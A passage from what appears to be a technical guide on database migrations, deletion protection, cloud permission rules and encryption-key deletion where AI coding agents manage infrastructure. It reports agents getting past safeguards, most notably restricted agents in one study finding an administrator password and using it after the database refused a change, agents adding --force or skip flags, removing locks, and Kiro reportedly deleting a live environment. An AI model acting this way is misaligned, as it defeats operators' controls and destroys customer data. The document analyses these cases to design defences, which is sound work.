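Before stage 6, the team needs to find anything else that still uses `address`, such as a monthly sales report. Microsoft recommends searching the record of recent queries, and advises against removing permission to read the column because that "turns discovery into an outage". Barnett suggests renaming the old column first, which also breaks whatever depends on it but takes one line to reverse. It seems best to search the queries and then rename the column. How long the team waits matters more than which method it uses, since a monthly report may not run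 for weeks. *How to Manage the 50/50 State*, from the handbook of the US government's Login.gov service, describes waiting two to four weeks and checking the logs before removing an old web address from the service's code.

An agent can write all six stages in a few minutes and may put them in one commit, which brings back the problems of the single command. For a similar change, Prisma uses five separate deployments and tells the team to let each one finish before merging the next. PlanetScale has a bot that comments on proposed schema changes with the safe order, which is to change the schema first when adding a column and the code first when removing one. The shop could enforce that order automatically.

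Some research systems are designed to avoid migrating in stages. *Living Databases* (2026) describes BullFrog, which makes the new schema available immediately and converts old data when a query first needs it. Applications can keep using the old schema as long as the change is backward compatible.

### Changes that are harder to reverse

Suppose the agent changes delivery prices from decimals to whole numbers:

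```
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN delivery_price TYPE integer;
```

If an agent changes a shop's price column from decimals to whole numbers, PostgreSQL rounds 4.99 to 5, and converting the column back gives 5.00. If the agent limits addresses to 50 characters and some are longer, the command fails. Adding `USING address::varchar(50)` makes PostgreSQL cut off the ends silently instead, and an agent trying to clear the error might well add it. A filter that blocks dangerous keywords may not help. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran 22 scripted mistakes on four database systems, and their filter let a narrowing type change through because it couldn't recognise the command as destructive. With expand and contract, the shop would put the rounded prices in a new column and keep the originals until the last stage.

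Merging columns can make rolling back unsafe before stage 4. If version 1 stores `street` and `city` separately and the new column combines them, an address such as "Flat 2, 12 High Street, Leeds" can't be split reliably. The application can write to both the old and new columns while customers fill in two boxes. Once version 1.2 shows them a single box, the application has to guess what to put in the old columns. The shop should keep the two boxes until it no longer needs version 1.

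A new value can cause problems even when the table's structure stays the same. Suppose version 2 introduces the order status `part_refunded`, which version 1 doesn't recognise and might treat as unpaid. The two-release method that AWS uses for file formats works here too. The first release can read the new value, and the second writes it. Once the second is live, rolling back to version 1 would require changing the `part_refunded` orders to a status it recognises, and the shop would lose track of which orders had a partial refund unless it saved a list.

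Long locks harm customers even when the migration is correct. Most forms of `ALTER TABLE` in PostgreSQL take a lock that blocks every other read and write on the table. According to the database tool vendor DB Pro, lengthening a text limit doesn't rewrite the table, but most other type changes rewrite all of it under that lock. At two orders a second, the `orders` table gains 63 million rows a year, and a ten-minute rewrite would make the shop miss 1,200 orders. The quick rename can also block orders, though for less time. If a five-minute report is reading the table, the rename waits for the report to finish, and every new order waits behind the rename. Running `SET lock_timeout = '2s'` first makes PostgreSQL cancel the rename if it waits more than two seconds for the lock, and the agent can try again later.

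Requiring a value in `shipping_address` normally makes PostgreSQL scan the table under the same lock. The manual describes a way to split the work:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT shipping_address_required
  NOT NULL shipping_address NOT VALID;
ALTER TABLE orders VALIDATE CONSTRAINT shipping_address_required;
```

The first command applies the rule only to new rows, and the second checks existing rows under a lighter lock that lets orders continue. But version 1 leaves `shipping_address` empty, so adding the rule before stage 5 would make every order fail after a rollback to version 1.

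### When a migration stops halfway

If the copying in stage 3 stops after 40 million rows, nothing breaks, because version 1.1 still reads `address`. Running the program again copies the rest. Copying everything in one transaction lets PostgreSQL undo all of it after a failure, but a single large update holds locks for much longer. Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations* puts the copying and the schema change in the same transaction. That suits a small table, but on the shop's `orders` table, the lock from adding the column would last until the copying finished.

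Kaya and colleagues dropped a table inside a transaction and then tried to roll back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB had already committed the deletion. The researchers also scripted other schema mistakes, including a migration that failed midway. Without a backup, these mistakes permanently lost data on every system where they applied.

A migration can also stop because production differs from the system it was tested on. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) reports two interrupted runs on a banking system. The migrations dropped 162 indexes and other objects by name, and three names in one environment didn't match. An agent could get past such an error by adding `IF EXISTS`, which skips a missing object. The run would then finish, but the index would remain under its other name.

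### Comparing the expected costs

When a release goes wrong, the team can estimate the cost of each remedy:

*C* = *h* × *t* + *L* + *p* × *F*

Here *h* is the harm per minute, *t* is the recovery time in minutes, and *L* is the value of the orders and data that the remedy itself loses. The remedy fails with probability *p*, and failure adds a cost *F*. Customers already overcharged need refunds either way, so the refunds don't affect the choice.

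The shop's faulty checkout overcharges 12 customers a minute. If each one costs $10 in refunds and staff time, *h* is $120. Assume that a lost order costs $20 and that a failed remedy leaves the fault live for another 15 minutes, so *F* is $1,800. Rolling back takes one minute and fails 2 percent of the time. An engineer's fix takes 31 minutes, including a minute to roll it out, and an agent's takes three. Either fix fails 20 percent of the time.

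| Database change in the release | Roll back | Engineer's fix | Agent's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand and contract, up to stage 4 | **$156** | $4,080 | $720 |
| Rename in a single command | $1,156 | $4,080 | **$720** |
| Columns merged and originals dropped, an hour ago | Over $144,000 | $4,080 | **$720** |

In the first row, the team restores only the code and loses no data. Rolling back is still the better choice with a faster agent. Even if the agent wrote the fix instantly, the rollout would take a minute, so fixing forward would be better only if less than 2 percent of its fixes failed.

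The agent's speed matters in the second row. Rolling back also means reversing the rename, and about 50 orders fail in the process, which costs $1,000. That is still cheaper than waiting for the engineer but more expensive than the agent's fix. However, a ten-minute canary raises the cost of the agent's fix to $1,920, which makes rolling back the better choice again. Skipping the canary is risky too, because a bad fix that also stopped the checkout for five minutes would add $12,000 in lost orders. The agent's fix would be the cheaper option only if fewer than about 3.6 percent of its fixes did this.

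In the third row, version 1 can't run on the new table, so rolling back means restoring the whole database to its state before the release and losing 7,200 orders. Fixing forward would stay cheaper for about 20 hours, so the team should choose it whether an agent or an engineer writes the repair, although using the agent saves $3,360.

The failure rates are guesses until a team measures them, for example by rehearsing rollbacks. Often the best first move is to reduce *h*. If the shop turns off `new_checkout` and the old checkout works with the current table, the overcharging stops within seconds. The team can then spend an hour on a fix and test it properly.

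### Prisma's safeguards against agents

Migration tools have begun to treat agents differently from people. In August 2025, Prisma (2025) released version 6.15 of its library, whose command-line tool detects when Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider or Replit is running it. If one of these agents tries to run `prisma migrate reset --force`, which deletes and recreates the database, the command fails with an error message that names the agent and includes instructions for it. According to Prisma's documentation, the agent must explain the action, warn that it destroys all data, ask whether the database is for development or production, and get the user's explicit consent.

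This safeguard is useful, but it works only if Prisma recognises the agent. It also covers only commands that go through Prisma, so an agent could still connect to the database directly and drop the tables with SQL.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on Prisma's own blog, Madden (2026) argues that database losses involving AI agents are "tool failures" more than agent failures. Older versions of Prisma suggested a reset whenever the database reached a state they couldn't handle. Error messages in such tools also explain how to bypass the prompt, for example by recommending `--force`. An agent trying to make a command succeed follows that recommendation. In one case Madden cites, a request about a single field ended with 87 tables dropped, because the connection settings pointed to production and the tool never checked.

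Madden's best example is the shadow database, a scratch copy in which older versions of Prisma replayed all earlier migrations to plan the next one. They wiped it at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. Anyone who pasted the production address into the shadow database setting would erase the production database by planning a migration. Blaming the tool seems fair, because a careful engineer could make that mistake too.

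Prisma 8 removes both the reset command and the shadow database. It also adds several checks:

- The database stores a marker showing which version of the schema it has. A migration refuses to run if the marker doesn't match its starting point.
- Each operation has a check before it and another after it. Adding a column, for instance, first confirms that the column is missing and then that it exists.
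- The plan labels each operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, so another program can block the destructive ones.
- A command that updates a development database stops if it would destroy data, and lists what it would destroy. The `-y` option accepts only the listed items.

The marker would catch many of the mistakes agents make, such as running a migration against the wrong database. But an agent can still add `-y`. Madden says the deletion would be "in plain view of review", which is true only if somebody reviews the change before the command runs. None of the checks would have prevented the shop's checkout failure, because they only compare the database with its intended schema. The single-command rename would pass them while version 1's Pods were failing.

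Madden accepts that no tool can stop an agent that holds the production credentials from using them directly. Prisma plans to address this with a Migration Runner, which would test a migration on a copy of the production database, then back up the real database immediately before running the migration remotely. The agent would hold only a token for requesting migrations. It could still request a harmful one, and restoring the backup would lose any orders placed since, so the shop would want an engineer to approve the migration between the test and the real run.

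*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar system that runs an agent's command in a sandbox and reports the effects before approving it. In one task, a command labelled "migrate" also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic mode would have allowed it. The system blocked the command after the sandbox showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, but the databases were far smaller than the shop's. Database size is also a weak signal because PostgreSQL doesn't shrink a table when someone drops a column, so the shop would have to compare columns and row counts as well.

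### How well agents write migrations

Much of the recent research on agents and migrations concerns translating databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL, which is a different task from changing a live table in stages. The results don't strongly favour agents. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), a program that copied the nearest known example did better than every system based on a language model. In *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026), a language model proposes translations and finds some of the dependencies, while ordinary programs check that nothing is missing and test the result. That division of work would also suit the shop's agent.

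Agents also tend to leave out rules that nobody has stated. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) asked language models to write SQL for a database whose schema didn't declare six natural rules, such as the uniqueness of certain identifiers. In all 60 trials where the prompt didn't state the rules either, the SQL checked none of them. The database itself should therefore enforce rules such as requiring an address for every order, because an agent's next script may not.

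Kaya and colleagues studied the situation closest to the shop's. They asked agents to add a required currency column to a live `orders` table, as one of several tasks on nine database systems. In half of the setups, the agent's account couldn't change the schema. This restriction had necessarily blocked every scripted schema mistake, while the keyword filter had blocked two thirds. But the researchers had also left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Across all tasks, agents with restricted accounts saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24, including 18 in the currency task. Typically, the database refused the change, and the agent then searched the tables, found the password and made the change as administrator.

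The main trials used four small open-weight models, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents. Stronger models might be more careful with a password they find but would also be better at finding one. Removing the agent account's permission to change schemas protects the shop only if the migration password isn't stored anywhere the agent can read.

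## Deletion protection and resource locks

Revoking an agent's permission to change the schema protects the tables only from SQL commands. If the agent also has the engineer's cloud credentials, it can delete the whole database server with one call to the provider. Deletion protection is a setting that makes the provider or tool refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off, so its value depends mostly on who can do that.

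### A lock in the Terraform code

Terraform's own lock is a line in the resource's code:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  # ...
  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

With `prevent_destroy` set, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy or replace the database, according to HashiCorp. The encryption change that forces a replacement would fail at the planning stage. `terraform destroy` would also fail at that stage, before Terraform had deleted anything else.

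The `prevent_destroy` lock disappears if someone removes the whole resource block. Suppose the agent reorganises the files and accidentally leaves out the `orders` database. Terraform finds the database in the state file but not in the code, so it plans to destroy it. Terraform doesn't save `prevent_destroy` in the state file, so the lock can't block the plan. Reverting a commit has the same effect if that commit added the database and its lock together. An engineer who wants Terraform to stop managing a database without deleting it can set `destroy = false` in the code.

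The lock is also missing when Terraform reads another project's state file, because the line that sets it is in the other project's code. The lock has no effect on AWS's command-line tool, which doesn't read Terraform code.

HashiCorp advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly because it makes some legitimate changes impossible. Its value must be a literal `true` or `false`, not a variable, so a team that uses the same code for testing and production can't lock production alone. An agent that can edit the code can remove this protection by deleting one line. A reviewer can catch this in time only by checking the commit before Terraform applies it.

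### Locks that the provider enforces

RDS, AWS's managed database service, has its own deletion protection. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), the protection applies in the web console, the command-line tool and the API, so it blocks a deletion whichever tool the agent uses. It also blocks a Terraform replacement, because Terraform normally has to delete the old database first.

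RDS deletion protection is on by default for databases that people create in the web console. Terraform and agents use the API, where the code or command has to ask for it. Anyone with permission to modify the database can turn it off, which AWS notes doesn't cause an outage:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-orders \
  --no-deletion-protection --apply-immediately
```

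The provider's lock takes effect later than `prevent_destroy`. If the agent ran `terraform destroy` with only the RDS lock in place, Terraform might delete parts of the shop's network before AWS blocked the database's deletion. The orders would survive, but the shop could be offline, so it's worth using both protections.

In Terraform, Google's managed databases have two deletion settings with confusingly similar names. According to a comment in Google Cloud's *Manage standard backups*, `deletion_protection` stops only Terraform from deleting the database, while `deletion_protection_enabled` makes Google refuse the deletion. The sample code below that comment sets `deletion_protection` to `false`, so an agent that copied it would switch off Terraform's lock.

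Google's provider-level lock doesn't prevent someone from stopping the database, deleting its backups or deleting the project that contains it, according to Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance*. A new read replica doesn't inherit the lock either. A team can block project deletion with a lien, as described in Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens*. The lien blocks nothing else, and removing it requires a separate permission, which the shop's agent doesn't need.

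In Microsoft Azure, a team can lock a resource, a resource group or a whole subscription. Everything inside inherits the lock, including resources added later. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes two levels: `CanNotDelete`, which blocks deletion but allows changes, and `ReadOnly`, which blocks both. If an agent tries to delete a resource group that contains one locked resource, Azure refuses the whole request and deletes nothing in the group.

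Azure's locks apply to management commands but don't protect data. Even with a `ReadOnly` lock on a database server, an agent can delete every row in the database. Similarly, a lock blocks the management command "File Shares - Delete" but not "Delete Share", which deletes a file share through a request sent directly to the storage service. A `CanNotDelete` lock should also let an agent detach a disk from a virtual machine, because that only modifies the machine. Any program that needed the disk would then fail, even though the disk would still exist.

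Locks can also interfere with routine work. A `ReadOnly` lock on a resource group stops everyone from restarting the virtual machines in it. A `CanNotDelete` lock on the group that Azure's backup service creates makes backups fail, because the service can't delete old restore points. An agent asked to fix the backups might correctly identify the lock as the cause and remove it. If the lock was on the whole subscription, everything else in the subscription would lose its protection too. The team can prevent this by not giving the agent Owner, User Access Administrator, or any other role that can remove locks.

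### Four settings in CloudFormation

In CloudFormation, no single setting protects a database from every kind of deletion. The table shows what happens when each setting is used alone.

| Setting | Someone deletes the stack | An update removes the database | An update replaces the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination protection | Blocked | Database deleted | Old database deleted |
| Stack policy against replacement and deletion | Database deleted | Blocked | Blocked |
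| `DeletionPolicy: Retain` | Database kept | Database kept | Old database deleted |
| `UpdateReplacePolicy: Retain` | Database deleted | Database deleted | Old database kept |

Termination protection is off by default. Switching it on or off requires a separate permission, `cloudformation:UpdateTerminationProtection`, so the shop can let its agent update the stack without letting it turn protection off. But AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted* warns that an update to a protected stack can still delete a stack nested inside it.

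A stack policy covers updates. This one lets the agent resize the shop's database but not replace or remove it:

```
{ "Statement": [
  { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "Update:*",
    "Principal": "*", "Resource": "*" },
  { "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": ["Update:Replace", "Update:Delete"],
    "Principal": "*",
    "Resource": "LogicalResourceId/OrdersDatabase" }
] }
```

AWS's *Prevent updates to stack resources* warns that a single rule allowing updates to everything except the database doesn't reliably protect it. CloudFormation checks the resource's name and type separately and blocks the update only if both checks fail. An agent could easily write this rule because it seems simpler, and the mistake might go unnoticed until an update replaced the database.

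Anyone with the `SetStackPolicy` permission can override a CloudFormation stack policy for a single update. AWS recommends stack policies only as a fail-safe against accidents and tells customers to control access through permissions.

The other two settings, `DeletionPolicy` and `UpdateReplacePolicy`, are part of the template and decide what happens to a resource that CloudFormation would otherwise delete. AWS's *DeletionPolicy attribute* says that CloudFormation by default takes a snapshot of a standalone RDS database before deleting it. When CloudFormation replaces a resource, it deletes the old one by default, and AWS lists no exception for RDS. A team that has seen CloudFormation save a snapshot before a deletion might wrongly expect one after a replacement. `UpdateReplacePolicy` also has a `Snapshot` option, but if the resource type doesn't support snapshots, CloudFormation deletes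 the old resource.

### Rules that deny deletion to a role or an account

AWS checks the caller's permissions before it carries out a request. A rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it (AWS, 2025), so a denial applies even if the agent's role has administrator rights.

The simplest protection is to give the agent its own role without permission to delete resources. In its security guidance for agents, AWS tells teams to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, whatever its task, and recommends permission boundaries, which cap what a role can do even if a developer later grants it more permissions. These measures help only if the agent uses the restricted role instead of the engineer's credentials.

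A company with several AWS accounts can also apply a rule to a whole account, using a service control policy. The shop's policy might include this:

```
{ "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
    "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot",
    "rds:DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "ArnNotLike": {
    "aws:PrincipalARN": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/database-admin"
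  } } }
```

Only the `database-admin` role can now delete databases or their backups. The rule blocks even the account's administrators and its root user, who otherwise has full access. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists some exceptions, including the management account, which controls the other accounts, so the shop should keep both its database and its agent out of the management account. If someone turns off service control policies for the organisation, AWS detaches them all, and turning the feature on again doesn't reattach them.

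The exception for `database-admin` is a weak point because an agent that can edit roles could give itself access to that role, so the shop needs to block that change too. The rule also covers only the actions it names. For example, a policy in AWS's *General examples* blocks callers from stopping or terminating a virtual machine unless they have logged in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The policy doesn't cover detaching disks, so an agent with permission to detach them could still do so.

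An agent without a phone can still pass a check that requires a phone code, because the temporary credentials from such a login remain valid for the rest of the session. If an engineer enters a code in the morning and the agent uses the same terminal in the afternoon, the agent doesn't need a new code.

AWS can also label requests that pass through its own servers for agents and block deletions only in labeled requests, but requests an agent makes with the ordinary command-line tool are not labeled.

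The next table is for a setup where Terraform manages the shop's database. The agent's credentials let it modify and delete the database, but not edit the account's policy or use `database-admin`.

| What the agent does | `prevent_destroy` | RDS deletion protection | Account-wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs `terraform destroy` | Whole run blocked | Database kept; other resources may go | Database kept; other resources may go |
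| Applies a change that replaces the database | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Removes the database's block from the code and applies it | Database deleted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deletes the database with AWS's command-line tool | Database deleted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Switches off any lock it can, then deletes the database | Database deleted | Database deleted | Blocked |
| Empties the `orders` table with SQL | Orders deleted | Orders deleted | Orders deleted |

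The last row needs permissions inside the database. These could let the agent's database account read and add orders but not delete them or drop the table.

### Final snapshots and automated backups

If a deletion does go through, two options in the request determine which backups survive. On AWS's command line, a request that keeps as much as possible looks like this:

```
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-orders \
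  --final-db-snapshot-identifier shop-orders-final \
  --no-delete-automated-backups
```

The first option takes a final snapshot, which never expires. The alternative, `--skip-final-snapshot`, takes none. The second option keeps the automated backups, which AWS otherwise deletes with the database, as it did at DataTalks.Club. Manual snapshots survive in any case, as do automated backups that the team has copied to another AWS region. If the database has a read replica in the same region, AWS turns the replica into an independent database, but `terraform destroy` would delete the replica too if Terraform managed it.

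AWS recommends taking a final snapshot even when keeping the automated backups, because those eventually expire. Keeping the automated backups is also useful when there is a final snapshot, because the snapshot contains the data only as it was at the end, whereas the automated backups can restore any moment within their retention period. If the agent rounds every delivery price and then deletes the database an hour later, the final snapshot contains the rounded prices, but the automated backups can recover the originals.

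RDS can take a final snapshot only while the database is in its normal "available" state, so a request to delete a failed database has to skip the snapshot. An agent told to clear away a broken database could therefore get an error, add `--skip-final-snapshot` and delete it. The data may still be recoverable, so an engineer should decide whether to skip the snapshot.

Google also lets a team keep a database's backups after deleting the database. According to Google Cloud, these backups become independent of the database, and Google stores them with the project. The same credentials may be able to delete both the database and the backups, so the agent shouldn't have permission to delete either.

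### When the agent can remove the lock

The main objection to deletion locks is that an agent with permission to delete a database can often unlock it first. Unlocking an RDS database takes one extra command. AWS's web console asks people to type "delete me" before it deletes a database, but the command-line tool has no such step. The agent also learns what to turn off when a deletion is refused, because the error message has to indicate that protection is on. Madden made a similar complaint about database tools that recommend `--force` in their error messages. If the agent removes the lock to get past it, nobody else has checked whether the database should be deleted.

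Google's permissions illustrate the difference between a lock and an independent check. An editor of a database can switch off its deletion protection with, in Google's words, "no extra permissions". By default, deleting the database requires a more powerful role, according to Google Cloud's *Delete instances*. An agent with only the editor role could remove the lock, but the missing permission would still prevent it from deleting the database.

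Even so, a removable lock can stop a common kind of accident, where nobody realises what a command will affect. Grigorev and his agent both thought `terraform destroy` would remove some duplicate resources. If the command had been refused with an error naming the course database, they could have seen that it was also going to be deleted, and at least one of them would probably have stopped.

A lock is less useful when the agent knows which database it is deleting but is wrong about whether anyone needs it. If the shop's agent has concluded that `shop-orders` is a leftover test copy, it already expects to delete that database, so the refusal gives it no reason to reconsider. The team might give it one by writing "live customer orders, ask the database team before removing" in the notes field of an Azure lock or the reason field of a Google lien. An agent that reads this has evidence against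 its assumption, but it still has to look up the note.

There is little direct evidence on how agents respond to locks. The closest comes from Kaya and colleagues, whose restricted agents used the administrator's password in nearly a quarter of the trials in which they saw it. So a refusal doesn't reliably make an agent stop and ask. Agents may be more willing to switch off deletion protection, because doing so is a documented step that needs no stolen password. But the models in that study were small, and they mostly used the password for a change they had been asked to make. Testing agents with removable locks on an emulated database would take few resources and be much more informative.

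Teams can also set up an alert for when deletion protection is switched off, using a rule like the one in detection.fyi's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled*. This might leave time to stop a human attacker or a careless engineer, but an agent can send the deletion request a second later. AWS can't cancel a deletion once it has begun, according to Paws' *Delete Db Instance*, a manual page for using AWS from the R programming language. With the alert, the team could still turn to its backups sooner.

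For the shop, the best arrangement is to use the locks against accidents and the account-wide rule for everything else. A person with the `database-admin` role would then have to carry out any deletion. This would rarely be an inconvenience, because a shop almost never needs to delete its orders database.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, an interruption at AWS led to a public dispute about whether Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, or its permissions were to blame.

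The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to a summary by the technology news site GeekWire, the engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this and another recent outage were "small but entirely foreseeable", and that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention.

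Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. GeekWire places that region in mainland China. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the problem.

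Amazon called the claim that the second outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the outage had happened elsewhere in the company. The Financial Times had reported Amazon's position that it didn't involve a customer-facing AWS service.

The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible, since an agent can make a bad decision while using a role that is too broad. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved or address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It calls the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted. But the newspaper's account of Kiro's reasoning comes from unnamed sources, and neither Amazon nor the newspaper has published the commands or the role's permissions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an engineer with the same access would have made the same choice.

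Amazon is right that a narrower role would probably have prevented the interruption, but that doesn't make the agent's decision irrelevant. People with broad permissions usually hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix a fault in it, and AWS warns in its guidance for agents that an agent given a person's credentials lacks that person's judgement. Under either explanation, the team needed to restrict what the agent could delete.

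Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. This review requires a second person, unlike a lock that the agent can remove itself. How well it works depends on what the reviewer approves, which Amazon doesn't specify. A reviewer could stop a proposed deletion if they see it, but if they only approve temporary access, they may never see the commands the agent runs. In that case, the agent's role would still need to exclude deletion permissions.

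Amazon later said that only one of the outages on its shopping site had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Those outages didn't involve AWS and aren't further evidence about Kiro. A deletion lock might not have helped with them either, since the engineer, rather than the AI tool, acted on the advice.

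## Rotated keys, deleted names and the waiting periods before permanent loss

If no lock stops a deletion, the team may still be able to cancel it, because some providers impose a waiting period between a deletion request and permanent loss. For the shop's encryption key, this period is the last chance to correct a mistake, because nobody can rebuild the key from code.

### Why a replacement with the same settings may not work

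A resource that Terraform recreates from code has the same settings as the original, but other systems may depend on the old key, address or name. If the shop's agent deletes the encryption key and someone applies the code again, the new key can't decrypt the old invoices. A new storage bucket's name may not match the links in customers' emails.

Keeping a copy of a key's secret material doesn't always let you recover data after deleting the key. AWS's key service, KMS, lets customers import their own material. But if they delete a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts, a second key made from the same material can't decrypt the old data. AWS explains that KMS ties everything it encrypts to metadata that only the original key has.

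An asymmetric key has a public half for encrypting and a private half for decrypting. A team that kept the imported key material can rebuild the deleted key, but the new key will have a different ID, so the team must write a new access policy and update every permission that names the old ID. Anyone who already has the public half can keep encrypting messages after the deletion, with no warning that nobody can read them.

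### Rotating, disabling and destroying a key

AWS KMS can rotate a key by giving it new material under the same ID. It encrypts new data with the new material and keeps every earlier version until someone deletes the whole key. The shop's old invoices therefore stay readable, and the rotation doesn't need to be rolled back.

A team can also rotate a key by hand, creating a second key and switching the application to it. AWS's *Rotate keys manually* tells customers to keep the original key enabled, because the old data still needs it. Rotation does not re-encrypt any data, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site. If the shop's agent rotated the key this way and assumed that KMS had re-encrypted the old invoices, it might delete the old key as a leftover.

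| What the agent does to the old key | Can the shop read its old invoices? | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates it under the same ID | Yes | Not needed |
| Replaces it by hand and leaves it enabled | Yes | Switch the application back, but keep the new key for files saved in the meantime |
| Disables it | No | Enable it |
| Schedules its deletion | No | Cancel the deletion, then enable the key |
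| Lets the waiting period end | No | Impossible |

AWS KMS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, 30 by default, and the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer. The key stops working when the waiting period starts, so a customer who tries to download an old invoice encrypted with the key the next day will fail, even though the key is still recoverable. AWS's *Cancel key deletion* notes that the key is disabled after its deletion is canceled. An agent that cancels the deletion and reports that the key is restored may therefore leave every old invoice unreadable.

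According to AWS's instructions, whoever schedules a key's deletion chooses the length of the waiting period. An agent trying to finish quickly can choose seven days. It could also cancel a colleague's 30-day request and submit a new one for seven days. The shop's agent needs to use keys, not delete them, so the shop should not give it permission to schedule deletions.

### A disk that works until someone detaches it

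Sometimes nothing fails during the waiting period. KMS rarely encrypts large amounts of data itself. It usually encrypts a smaller key, called a data key, and another service uses the data key on the files. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes what this means for a disk attached to a virtual machine:

1. When the disk is attached, AWS uses the KMS key to decrypt the disk's data key.
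2. The machine's hardware holds the data key and uses it for all reading and writing.
3. Someone disables the KMS key or schedules its deletion. The disk keeps working, because the hardware still has the data key.
4. Someone detaches the disk, and AWS removes the data key from the hardware.
5. The next attempt to attach the disk fails, because AWS can't decrypt the data key again.

Suppose the shop's photos of returned goods are on a disk like this, and nobody has detached it for six months. An agent looking for unused keys sees that the disk's key hasn't been used in that time and schedules the key for deletion. A week later the key is gone, but the photos still load. Then Kubernetes moves the Pod to another machine, and the photos are lost. Until the move, an engineer who notices the mistake can copy the photos to a disk with a different key.

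In 2026, AWS began recording when each key was last used. In the same announcement, AWS warns that a disk can run for years without any activity on its key, and it tells customers to check for dependent disks and snapshots no matter how long ago the key was last used. In most regions the record starts on 23 April 2026, so a key that the shop uses once a year, in March, would still look unused that December.

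The record is more useful for blocking deletions than for justifying them. On AWS, a team can add a rule to a key's policy that blocks anyone from disabling or deleting the key if it has been used in the past 365 days. This would protect a key used by a monthly job, but not the photos if the disk had been attached for more than a year.

Other companies' services may depend on the key too. Camunda, which sells software for automating business processes, lets customers encrypt their data with their own AWS key. Camunda's *Key state behavior* warns that the company can't recover the data if the customer permanently deletes that key.

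### Working out whether the waiting period is long enough

A waiting period of length *W* saves the data only if

*t*(detection) + *t*(response) < *W*

Detection time runs from the deletion request until someone realises it was a mistake. Response time covers everything after that, including finding a person with permission to cancel the deletion.

Suppose the shop has a key that only one job uses, a tax report that runs every 30 days. The agent schedules the key's deletion with a seven-day wait. If the request comes at a random point in the cycle, the job has a 7/30 chance, or about 23 percent, of running before KMS destroys the key. In the other 77 percent of cases, the job first fails after the key is gone.

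The actual chance is lower, because the team also needs time to respond. If that takes two days, the job has to fail in the first five days, and the chance falls to 5/30, or 17 percent. The timing may not be random either. An agent that cleans up as soon as the monthly report is finished always does so at the start of the cycle, so a seven-day wait never includes a run.

With a 30-day wait and the same two-day response, the chance is 28/30, or 93 percent. To be certain, the team would need 32 days, but KMS allows at most 30. AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* recommends disabling the key first and checking the logs for failed attempts to use it. Disabling has no deadline, so the team can wait 32 days, or a year if it has annual jobs. At worst, a report fails and someone has to run it again.

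The team can learn of the deletion request before anything fails, because AWS logs it and an alert on that log entry could reach an engineer within minutes. This alert protects the photos better than an alarm for attempts to use the key, which would not go off in their case. The engineer still has to know what the key is for, so the team should record that in the key's description when it creates the key.

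### Replaced passwords and access keys

A password controls access to data, but unlike an encryption key, it isn't needed to decode the data. If the shop loses the database password, an administrator can set a new one. The hard part is finding every program that still has the old password.

Suppose the agent changes the database password and updates the Secret that the shop's Pods read, but a nightly stock report has its own copy of the old password. PostgreSQL checks a password only when a program connects, so if the report keeps a connection open, it may keep working for days and then fail after an unrelated restart. Changing the password back would fix the report but lock out the Pods. The team can avoid this by creating a second database account, moving each program to it and then removing the first, as in an expand-and-contract migration.

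AWS access keys, which programs use to call AWS, allow the same approach because each user can have two at once. AWS's *How do I identify when an IAM access key was last used?* gives a command for checking when the old key was last used. The team should deactivate the old key for a while before deleting it, since a deactivated key can be turned on again.

Restoring the old value of a credential after it has been stolen is a mistake. In October 2026 attackers broke into the cloud hosting company Railway and decrypted variables from at most 1.85 percent of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Railway replaced its internal credentials and invalidated every user session and token. Scripts that used an old Railway token would have failed until their owners supplied a new one, but restoring the old tokens could have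 let the attackers back in. The attackers seem to have wanted customers' keys for AI services, which Railway couldn't replace because other companies had issued them.

### Names and addresses that someone else can claim

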